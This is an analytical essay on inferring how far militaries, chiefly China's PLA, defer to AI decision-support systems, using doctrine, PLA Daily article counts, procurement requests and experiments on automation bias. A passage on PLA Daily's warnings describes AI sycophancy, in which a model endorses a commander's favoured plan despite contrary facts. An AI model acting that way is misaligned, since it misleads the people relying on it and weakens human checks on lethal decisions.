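# Inferring how far a rival military defers to AI from what can be observed of it

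## What it means for a military command to defer to AI

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, propose targets and draft plans, and in most published accounts an officer still makes the final decision. *Deference* means how often, and with how little scrutiny, those officers follow the software's advice. *Delegation* means giving an AI system the authority to make a decision, or to act unless a human stops it. A government can publish its policy on delegation, but a defence ministry may not know how much its own staff defer. Rival governments want to estimate both, because a force that relies heavily on software may behave differently in a crisis, and because a promise to keep humans in command means little if they approve whatever the software recommends.

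### How a command turns information into orders

Command and control is a designated commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command from control. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, such as holding a valley and keeping a bridge intact. Control changes those conditions as the situation changes, for instance by sending a reserve company to a different road. The usual model of the process is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Sensors and patrols report what they see, staff officers assemble the reports into a picture of who is where, the commander chooses among options, and units carry out the order and report back. Boyd held that the side that completes this loop faster gains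 an advantage, and much of the military interest in AI comes from that idea.

AI can enter at any of the four steps, and the early ones matter more than they seem to. Software that picks which sources to query determines part of what the commander will know, as Richard and colleagues point out. This is true even if nobody has delegated a decision to the software.

Most of this software consists of *decision-support systems*, which sort data and propose targets, plans or courses of action to a human who decides. Bode (2025) writes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that militaries plan to use such systems at every level of command, but now focus on the tactical level (single units and engagements) and the operational level. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *DAF Battle Network as lethal as ever, says C3BM leader* describes a US Air Force event held to design AI tools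 for "match effectors", the step that finds the best available weapon for a target already identified.

At the operational level, commanders run a campaign across a whole theatre. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reported that the agents scan intelligence feeds and operational systems and give commanders targeting options "within seconds". Agent Network joins the Maven Smart System, which US forces already use to identify targets.

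National leaders make strategic decisions, including whether to fight at all. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could affect that choice. Leaders could delegate to an automated defence, which could then respond to a cyber attack, or to a combination of events involving underwater drones, with an act that starts a war. Alternatively, leaders could keep the decision themselves but use a decision-support system to forecast what an adversary will do, and they may defer to its forecast.

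Nuclear early warning shows why leaders may feel pressure to defer to AI. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt advocates' hope that AI will give leaders more time to think by spotting launches sooner. Even a very accurate detector will sometimes raise a false alarm, so someone has to check its warnings, and the checking may use up the time gained. Leaders who want to keep that time have to accept the warning without checking it.

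### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in* the loop if they must approve each action, *on* the loop if they can veto what the system is about to do, and *out* of the loop if they have no part in it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has categories that roughly match these, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) summarises. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further input after activation, and an operator-supervised one also lets the operator override it. The oldest examples are in air defence. Bode describes the French Crotale missile system, which automates detection and tracking and gives its operator a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

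The vocabulary is less settled than it sounds. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision of the US directive on autonomous weapons, corrected the belief that US policy required a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in the policy. The revised directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In July 2026, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described a dispute over what "autonomous weapon" means.

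The loop terms pose a worse difficulty for an outside analyst because they usually describe permission at the moment of firing. If software compiles a target list and an officer approves each entry at a glance, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous, since an operator selected its target.

### Reach, authority and deference

Outsiders often fail to distinguish between which decisions AI is involved in, who holds formal authority over them, and how far humans defer in practice. A plan for Brazil's forces, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), clearly sets out the first two, with AI involved in everything from spare parts to campaign plans and humans holding authority throughout. An AI agent could query logistics and maintenance data with considerable autonomy. For strategic work, it could produce analyses and scenarios, while generals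 and the defence ministry made every decision. It could propose courses of action to a theatre commander, who would have to approve them. At the tactical level, it could raise alerts and make suggestions, with weapons under direct human control. But an outsider couldn't tell from these permissions how often a theatre commander would reject a proposed course of action.

These quantities can vary separately. Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, has a fully automatic mode for tracking and targeting, which is deep delegation of one very narrow decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recounts a case from 2025 at the other extreme, in which US Major General William Taylor consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. Taylor kept all of his authority, and nobody outside his office can say how much weight the answers carried.

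Formal authority can also shift to an AI system without anyone ordering the transfer. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) recommends that a commander keep authority over the mission and delegate parts of its execution to AI, but the two can be hard to separate. Richard and colleagues imagine a coordination system that reorders priorities among units as a campaign develops. Reordering priorities is control, so the right to decide passes to the system by default.

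### Two headquarters under one rule

Two invented headquarters, North and South, use the same decision-support system under the same standing order that an officer must approve every strike. Each receives 60 proposals in a twelve-hour shift. North's officer spends about 12 minutes on each one, checks the date of the imagery, calls a second analyst when something looks odd, and rejects 20. South's officer spends 20 seconds on each, or 20 minutes in total, and rejects one.

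North and South have identical standing orders and software contracts, and their organisation charts put an approving officer in the same place. Each of North's 40 strikes and South's 59 has an officer's name against it, so either officer could truthfully tell a foreign delegation that a human approved every strike. Both headquarters could also describe themselves in the words of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, who spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" when Agent Network was launched, according to CDO Magazine. The two commands differ in how many recommendations their officers reject and how many minutes they spend reviewing them, which appear only in internal logs, if anyone records them.

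Suppose six of the 60 proposals are wrong. South rejected only one proposal, so it approved at least five of the wrong ones. North's 20 rejections may include all six or none, so a high rejection rate shows that the officer is willing to refuse, but not whether he refuses the right proposals. A low rate is just as ambiguous. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so South's 98 per cent could reflect excellent software or an officer who approves out of habit. They argue that in either case, a system whose recommendations are almost always approved has in effect taken over the decision, and they want militaries to record each rejection with its reasons.

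There may have been a real case like South. Amoroso and colleagues draw on reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, a system that marked suspected militants in Gaza for the Israeli military. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, and called the staff a "rubber stamp". Another source, speaking of target production more generally, said that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers have a career motive to defer, because an officer who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who approves can blame the machine.

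Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, much of the deference came from individual reviewers following policy set from above. The two readings call for different remedies, and analysts still cannot tell which is correct, even though insiders in this war talked to reporters.

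Better design helps only to a limited extent. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard and recommends four properties instead. Staff must be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Uncertain or serious cases must go automatically to a higher level of review, and no output may trigger force by itself. A system with all four properties makes North possible, but the same system could still be running in South.

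### Evidence that people differ

Researchers distinguish two errors in relying on automated advice. *Automation bias* is relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting it in favour of one's own judgement, even when evidence shows that the algorithm is more reliable. Deference is broader than automation bias, since an officer who nearly always follows an excellent system defers heavily and may be right to. Aversion can also be deadly. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

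Kahn and colleagues measured both errors in future officers. The director of a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, invited 529 cadets to take an online test, and 236 took it in May 2025. For comparison, the researchers took a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and used only the 702 respondents who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten scored rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants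 then kept or changed their first answer, so they all had the same formal authority over the final answer.

The analysis of errors used the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer by eye.

| AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow a correct recommendation, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
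| Predicted chance of following wrong advice, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are higher because they cover only the trials in which the AI was wrong. Even after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, the cadets' rate is less than half the public's. The cadets also took the adviser's testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not. The matched public changed their answers at nearly the same rate either way, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

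The figures for aversion deserve less trust. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. But if 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, they would have received about 519 AI recommendations, and the analysis counts 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms. This problem doesn't affect the result on automation bias, because a cadet can switch to a wrong answer only if the advice contradicted the first one.

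The experiment tested cadets rather than serving officers, and no lives depended on their answers. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and the comparison group came from nine countries, so the gap may partly reflect date or nationality as well as military training, whose effect the study did not isolate. The study also could not detect cases in which an officer misses a threat because the system raised no alert. It does show that two groups with identical authority over identical decisions can defer at very different rates. But an analyst has no basis for applying the cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent to Chinese or Russian staff officers, or even to a fatigued American officer.

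### A scale of delegation

The scale below combines formal authority with deference. It applies to one kind of decision in one command, because a single frigate may run its close-in gun at level 4 and its land-attack missiles at level 2.

| Level | What the AI does | What the humans do | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide unaided | None needed |
| 1 | Sorts and displays information | Draw up the options and choose | In |
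| 2 | Proposes targets, plans or actions | Study each proposal and reject some | In |
| 3 | Proposes targets, plans or actions | Approve nearly all, after little study | In |
| 4 | Acts unless a human stops it | Watch, and can veto | On |
| 5 | Acts | Take no part once it is running | Out |

North is at level 2 and South at level 3. Formal delegation begins only at level 4, but level 3 is so close to it in effect that leaving it out would hide the most important case. The order is imperfect, because an alert supervisor at level 4 may influence events more than a tired approver at level 3.

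A command's level of deference can also change while its orders stay the same. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that reassigns units. Its output determines how many items each officer must watch, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest. If North's proposals rose tenfold and its staff did not grow, the time available for each would fall from 12 minutes to 72 seconds. Other shifts are planned. A government may authorize subordinates in advance to act if their superiors cannot be reached, which is called *predelegation*. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation after an attack on its leadership.

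A rival wants to know where a force falls on this scale because, in a crisis, a warning or an offer to stand down works only if it reaches someone who can still change what happens next. At level 2 there is such a person, who is used to rejecting the AI's recommendations. At level 3 that person may simply accept them, and at levels 4 and 5 the first shots may be fired before any human makes a decision. The level also affects how far a false reading, accidental or planted, can get before someone questions it. A pledge that a human will approve every strike is kept at both level 2 and level 3, so a government that signs an agreement on those terms needs evidence beyond the text to learn at which of the two levels the other side operates.

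## Reading doctrine and official military writing

Official writing is the easiest evidence to obtain about a rival's use of AI, and China publishes a great deal of it. The PLA calls the change it wants *intelligentization* (智能化). Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes this as a move from "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and shared information, to warfare based on AI and automation. The PLA has set 2035 as a milestone for modernisation, with AI among the main pillars. The Chinese analysts whom Yuan surveys expect AI to process data faster, improve commanders' picture of the battlefield, speed up decisions and support war games. They also warn that it could reduce the time available for nuclear decisions and produce wrong assessments from sparse or biased data. This literature shows what the PLA wants, but not how often Chinese officers reject a machine's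 proposal.

### Ranking the texts

Texts differ in how firmly they commit the institution. Regulations rank highest, because officers who break them face punishment, but armies usually keep their operational regulations secret, and the published ones mostly deal with other matters. Next comes the People's Liberation Army Daily, or PLA Daily (解放军报), the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. Lim (2026) notes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorization. Academy and technical journals come third, and individual authors writing on their own account come last.

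The ranking is less clear within the newspaper. An unsigned editorial carries the paper's own authority, while a signed essay on its Military Forum page presents an argument that the editors were willing to print. More authoritative texts also tend to be less detailed. A regulation may require a commander's approval, but a journal article by the engineers is more likely to describe what the commander sees on the screen. The lower-ranking text can therefore be more useful for estimating deference, even if it describes only a prototype.

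### Description, aspiration and comment on foreign armies

Some articles report actual events. 何 and 陈 (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* ("Don't let the 'AI helper' become a leak"), describe an incident in a Guangxi detachment of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. A soldier who wanted a better training plan was about to type his unit's running standards and scoring rules into an AI app on his phone. His platoon leader stopped him, and the detachment gave its troops cards on using AI safely. This counts as description because the article names a place, a unit and a completed event, even if the reporters chose the story to teach a lesson. It is evidence that soldiers ask AI for fitness advice, but it has no bearing on command.

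Theory essays are harder to interpret because they often use the present tense for things that do not exist yet. *管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* ("A look at the inner mechanisms of intelligentized battle management"; 张, 朱 and 陈, 2026) describes a system that sends targets to the whole force as a list of tasks instead of telling each unit which target to hit. Each node in the network assesses its own condition, the effort of moving and its chance of survival. The nodes compare results, and the best-placed one automatically "claims" the task. If the enemy destroys that node, another takes over. This amounts to predelegation to software, because planners load rules of engagement and target features into the nodes' models before the battle so that nodes that cannot exchange information still reach similar judgements.

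The essay is better evidence of a goal that the editors find acceptable than of current PLA practice, because it opens with the "future battlefield" and the passage names no unit, exercise or fielded system. If it did describe current practice, it would put PLA targeting at level 4 or 5 on the scale in the previous section. A human commander supplies the intent, a planning engine breaks it into subtasks with limits attached, and no officer in the passage approves the match between weapon and target. The commander keeps command, as Richard and colleagues define it, while much of the control passes to machines.

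Headlines can also mislead readers about which army an article covers. 中国军网's *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI reshapes the command support system of modern war") sounds as if it is about the PLA, but the website, China Military Online, filed it under foreign militaries. Commentary on foreign wars can still make an argument about the PLA. An essay in 解放军报 (2021) listed how long the OODA loop had taken in other countries' wars: about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. It also described decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone as "dull and slow", a criticism that applies to Chinese commanders as well. In PLA commentary on the Iran war, claims about foreign forces likewise need to be separated from claims that also apply to the PLA.

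### Lim's count of PLA Daily

Anyone can find a quotation to support either side, so tracking change over time requires counting. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The counts come from the subset of about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control.

Lim searched the full text of each article for Chinese keywords and identified themes from combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. No human reader or trained classifier sorted the articles. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or responsibility for it, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

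| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the 3.4-fold rise that Lim emphasises follows from the growth in writing about AI. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, the paper would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025 instead of 153, which leaves only 36 to explain. The rise in the share may also be due to chance. If each article were an independent draw, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the underlying share had not changed.

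The total number of AI articles is also a poor denominator, because it includes articles on subjects such as drones that may never raise the question of who decides. The number of articles that link AI to command would be a better denominator. Lim reports that these "roughly tripled", so the share of them asserting human authority would have risen by about an eighth or, given the word "roughly", perhaps not at all.

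The keyword method also introduces errors. A search for "human-in-the-loop" could pick up a Chinese essay about Pentagon policy, or one predicting that humans will soon leave the loop. It would miss an author who makes the same point in unusual words. If 20 of the 2025 articles were false matches and none of the 2018 ones were, the 2025 share would drop to 5.3 per cent. Lim says that the numbers measure how often the paper uses a framing and do not replace close reading. Lim offers the article-level counts on request, so another analyst could read a random 50 of the 153 articles and estimate the error.

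The raw count does show that a regular reader saw the message about once every eight days in 2018 and every two or three days in 2025. The share shows that the editors did not drop the message as enthusiasm for AI grew, which is the more important part of Lim's finding and still holds after the change of denominator. Lim treats it as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, but does not claim that the institution is sincere.

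Neither figure measures deference. Officers in North and South, the two invented headquarters, could read the same reminder while one headquarters continued to reject 20 proposals a shift and the other only one. The message also permits more delegation than it appears to. According to Lim, the paper's discussion of autonomy allows commanders to delegate bounded tasks to machines as long as they keep the authority to intervene. "The commander has final authority" is therefore compatible with levels 2, 3 and 4.

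A *likelihood ratio* measures how far such evidence should move an estimate. It is the probability of an observation if delegation is high, divided by its probability if delegation is low. Suppose an analyst thinks PLA Daily would print these reminders with 90 per cent probability under high delegation and 95 per cent under low. The ratio is about 0.95, so an analyst who started at 50 per cent for high delegation would lower that estimate to about 49 per cent.

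### Warnings next to calls to adopt

PLA Daily warns about AI and urges officers to use it, sometimes in the same article. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports on a PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 about models that agree with users even when the facts contradict what the users say. The article called this a "severe threat" because a model could endorse the plan a commander already favoured and ignore the alternatives. It also described generative AI as rapidly entering command and control, intelligence assessment and war-gaming.

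If a sycophantic system learns to propose what its commander likes, the commander will approve nearly everything and the log will look like South's, even though the system is following the commander. An outsider who obtained the approval rate would wrongly conclude that the commander was deferring to the system. The plans would still be as poorly checked as South's.

Twelve days later the paper printed an essay by 朱 and 蔡 (2026), *辩证看待精确指挥，探讨其内涵特点与实践路径* ("Viewing precise command dialectically"). They told commanders to use technology to gather finer detail and to keep a firm hold on key units. They also warned that pursuing precision mechanically leads to misjudgement and rigid tactics, and that commanders must be able to decide on incomplete information. They were partly worried that senior officers would use the technology to meddle in their subordinates' work, so an analyst would be wrong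 to count this warning as fear of obedience to machines.

The two attitudes can appear on the same day. On 8 December 2026, the date of the essay about nodes that claim their own tasks, the People's Daily website carried 解放军报's *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (2026) ("Harness intelligence while embracing it"), which covers both the gains for command and the "potential risks".

Pairing praise with caution looks like a habit of the genre, so a warning is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. For example, in May 2020, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, 解放军报 (2020) warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. That warning concerned an imagined, fully automated battlefield. By 2026 the newspaper was describing a fault that any chatbot user can observe. An analyst would expect a shift from imagined dangers to familiar ones as the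 tools arrive in headquarters, but two articles are too few to establish it.

### The purge as a motive

Lim's bolder argument is about why Xi Jinping might want commanders to rely on AI. China Leadership Monitor dates the start of the purges to July 2023, when Xi removed the leaders of the Rocket Force. Nine more officers were purged at a party meeting in October 2025. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Only one of the six people Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remains, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

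Lim connects this to an article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied PLA requests for proposals. They suggested that leaders who distrust the chain of command may look to decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. In Lim's account, leaders have carried out the purges out of distrust of human commanders and are investing in AI in the hope that machines can fill the gap.

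The motive is plausible, but the PLA was moving towards AI well before the gap opened. PLA Daily printed 967 articles on the subject in 2018 and complained about slow human decisions in 2021. Yuan records that Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" at the party congress of 2022. The same investment would probably be under way if Zhang Youxia still had his job. There is also no sign that Xi removed him to give AI a larger role. Deccan Herald's *How China's leader lost faith in his generals* cites accounts that the two men fell out when Xi wanted to promote the general in charge of the cleanup to a position rivalling Zhang's.

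It is also unclear whether a purge would make the remaining officers defer to software more or less. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the key leadership posts have permanent holders. An acting commander who fears investigation may follow the software to share the blame, the career motive that Amoroso and colleagues described. Or the commander may just as well refer every decision upward, which would make human approvals more frequent and slower.

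Lim's own analysis gives Xi a reason to distrust AI that relies on his officers' reports. Officers inflate those reports out of fear, so software that draws on readiness, logistics and personnel data will work from inflated figures. Systems that use sensor data, such as those for targeting, are much less affected. The leadership knows about the false reports. Its disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

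A motive to rely on AI can justify a somewhat higher starting estimate of how far the PLA defers to it. Evidence of practice would have to be something that changed after the purge, such as a rule that shortens the review of AI proposals or a course that trains acting commanders to work from a machine's plan. Lim mentions that only the Eastern and Central Theater Commands still have full generals in charge. If vacancies drive reliance on AI, the other three theater commands should rely on it more. The comparison would be rough, since the Eastern command faces Taiwan and may receive new systems first, but it is worth trying because the result could count against Lim's argument.

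Hindsight is a particular hazard here. The Jamestown Foundation observes that, after a purge, it is easy to see confirmation in every earlier article. In November 2025, PLA Daily declared that the fight against corruption had reached a "new critical juncture". Readers at the time could take that as a reference to He Weidong, a vice-chairman who had already been purged, and it looked like a hint about Zhang only later. Someone who now searches the newspaper for signs that Xi prefers machines to generals will find them too. Analysts can partly protect against this by writing down beforehand which phrases would count as evidence.

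### Three readings of one message

The insistence on human control could reflect a settled policy, as the message goes back to 2018 and Lim finds its substance remarkably consistent since then.

It could also reflect worry that practice is already drifting. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command skills can meet the algorithmic challenge"), published in 解放军报 on 3 December 2026, called for "reconfirming and strengthening" the irreplaceable role of human wisdom in war decisions. The wording suggests that this role is seen as under threat, though it may be a stock phrase. Lim adds that officers who defend the commander's role may be protecting their own standing against algorithms or politicians.

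Or the message could be meant to reassure outsiders. PLA Daily's editors know that foreign analysts read it, and Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions. But the paper's main audience is Chinese soldiers, and an essay on precise command is an unlikely place to reassure foreign diplomats.

More than one of these can be true at once, since a policy can stay settled while practice slips. Different texts would favour each.

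| Reading | Text that would favour it | Text that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled policy | Regulations and course books that specify who approves what, and the penalty for skipping a check | Rules that exempt urgent or wartime decisions |
| Worry about drift | Reports of officers in a particular unit who accepted a bad AI plan, with the remedy | The same general wording every year, without cases |
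| Reassurance for outsiders | Stronger wording in English, or just before arms talks, than in texts for officers | Equally strong wording in internal texts that leak |

The Guangxi story shows that PLA reporters write about mistakes in how troops use AI. A similar report from a command post, about a staff officer who passed on the system's plan unchecked, would be better evidence about deference than another hundred essays on the commander's final authority. It would also be harder to dismiss as propaganda, because it would embarrass the army. The essays are easy to fake, since one instruction to the editors could double their number. False regulations and course books would do the PLA more harm, because its own officers would learn from them and act on them.

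The lack of such a report is hard to interpret. Lim had the same difficulty when studying data quality. PLA Daily has printed some 340 articles that link AI to the quality of its data, and many others about false reporting, but Lim found none that linked the purges to false reports and those reports to worse military AI. Either the PLA has not noticed the connection or nobody is allowed to print it, and Lim concludes that open sources cannot show which is true. PLA Daily could similarly lack reports of officers routinely approving whatever AI proposes because the PLA has not noticed the habit, because nobody is allowed to print it, or because the habit does not exist.

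## Reading procurement records

Procurement records are less useful for propaganda than articles in PLA Daily, because a purchase costs the army far more than printing an article, and a notice that misdescribes the goods attracts the wrong bidders. In 2023 or 2024, iFlytek Digital, a company linked to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won a Chinese military contract for a 某辅助决策系统, "a certain decision-support system". The character 某 ("a certain") withholds the system's name. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) lists the contract among 20 AI-related ones that the company won in those two years. The award is good evidence that somebody in the Chinese military wanted decision-support software and agreed to pay for it, but it doesn't show whether the software worked or whether any officer has ever followed its advice.

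### From a request to an officer's habits

A published request for software is the first of several steps that may end with staff deferring to it, and each step needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request to contract | An award notice with a supplier and a price | The buyer cancels, or no suitable firm bids |
| Contract to delivery | Acceptance tests, final payment, a maintenance contract | The prototype does not work |
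| Delivery to use | Course books, complaints from users, footage of a working command post | The system stays in a laboratory or comes out only for visitors |
| Use to deference | Logs of recommendations, rejections and review times, or officers' own accounts | Staff consult the software and often overrule it |

Public records show fairly well whether a request led to a contract, but they contain almost nothing about whether staff defer to the resulting system. Suppose an analyst finds a request for software that proposes targets. The analyst estimates a 70 per cent chance that the request leads to a contract, a 60 per cent chance that a contract produces a working system, and a 40 per cent chance that a headquarters uses a working system daily. If staff who use such a system have a 50 per cent chance of approving nearly everything it proposes, the chance that this request ends in deference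 is about 8 per cent. All four figures are invented, but the last is the least certain. A typical request gives the analyst no basis for choosing between 20 and 80 per cent for it, and that range alone moves the result from about 3 to 13 per cent.

Careful analysts claim only what their evidence supports. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work, and that some units were therefore likely beginning to use it. Reuters claimed less in its review of Chinese patents and tenders, carried by The Jerusalem Post, because it could not establish whether all the products had been built.

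### What the PLA asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the largest public study of such requests. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The PLA posted them openly to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially ones that had not worked for it before.

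The researchers used a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger collection of procurement documents. The model also translated each document and extracted the project details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. They define "AI-related" broadly, to include anything that may involve AI systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection, processing and labelling of data. McFaul and colleagues developed the method for their study of contracts, and their keywords for contract titles include "data", "server" and "analysis". A person settled cases where the keywords and the language model disagreed, but an order for servers could still be included, so the 9,000 requests can't be counted as 9,000 AI systems.

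McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 award notices for the same two years as the 9,000 requests, but this doesn't mean that about a third of requests led to a contract. The award data has a gap from January to April 2023, and the PLA does not publish every award. The requests also include early announcements of intent as well as formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once.

Some of the command and decision-support software the PLA asked for would collect news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or political tension. One request was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", and at least one was for software to help operational-level commanders plan their response to major events at home or abroad. Other requests were for software to direct forces, including a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. How much the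 PLA would delegate to that system depends on the number of operators. If one operator supervised 80 aircraft, each would get 45 seconds of attention an hour, while 20 operators could give each aircraft 15 minutes.

US doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose the weapon and timing, engage, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA requests for targeting software that Probasco and colleagues found dealt with the first three steps, and a few dealt with the last. Software that finds and tracks ships can shape a commander's decision without proposing one, which would put it at level 1 on the delegation scale. Far fewer requests covered the steps where an officer chooses a weapon and gives the order. The PLA may not want AI in those steps yet, or it may buy that software in secret.

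The clearest request for delegation was in network security, where the PLA wanted software that would automatically collect data on network activity and take defensive action against any vulnerability it discovered. That would be level 4 or 5, though the decision is narrow and commercial security products already make similar ones. Another request, for an "active cyber defense" platform, included templates that Probasco and colleagues interpret as helping operators choose a response, which would be level 2 or 3. Both requests would count equally in a tally of military AI.

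Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set a schedule of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of prototypes and trial purchases, with low expectations for each one. The contract data fits that reading. Of the 2,857 award notices, 2,090 gave a value, and these totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven universities with deep ties to the defence industry, won close to $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System", which might pay for a demonstration but is too little to equip a theatre command.

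A short schedule is now weaker evidence that a project is only an experiment, because a firm can adapt a freely available model instead of training its own. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* lists private companies that won PLA contracts connected with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight language models. Buying is also increasing. The Chinese military published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 per cent.

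The study of requests includes no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so we can't tell from the study what share concerned decision support. The requests have since gone offline, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive. They invite questions, but readers can't check quotations against the originals. They also say that the requests can't be used to tell whether the PLA adopted anything that came of them.

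### Software for officers whom leaders distrust

In their summary, Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Later in the study they say only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason, citing an earlier article by Bresnick in *Foreign Affairs*. The claim about motive therefore rests on other research, and the procurement requests are only consistent with it. Lim's argument about the purges also cites an article by the same three researchers, so an analyst who treated Lim and the CSET study as independent sources on this point would count much of the same evidence twice.

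An army's motive for buying software affects what it will tell its officers to do when they disagree with the software. An army that buys it to save time may still want an experienced officer to reject a bad plan, but one that buys it because it considers the officer's judgement poor has less reason to encourage rejections, and may treat them as the errors it bought the software to prevent. If the claim is right, PLA staff would be closer to South than to North, even under a standing order that requires their approval.

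Distrust of officers could also lead the PLA to buy a different kind of system. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that leaders could seek AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers. Software for that purpose might show a general what every battalion is doing and let the general make decisions in place of the battalion's officers. Those officers would be obeying a general, as they always have, and any deference to AI would be the general's. A procurement request might reveal which kind of system the PLA wants. A request for terminals that recommend an action to a battalion commander, and alert a superior when the commander departs from it, would be much stronger evidence of pressure to defer than a request for a large map in a theatre headquarters.

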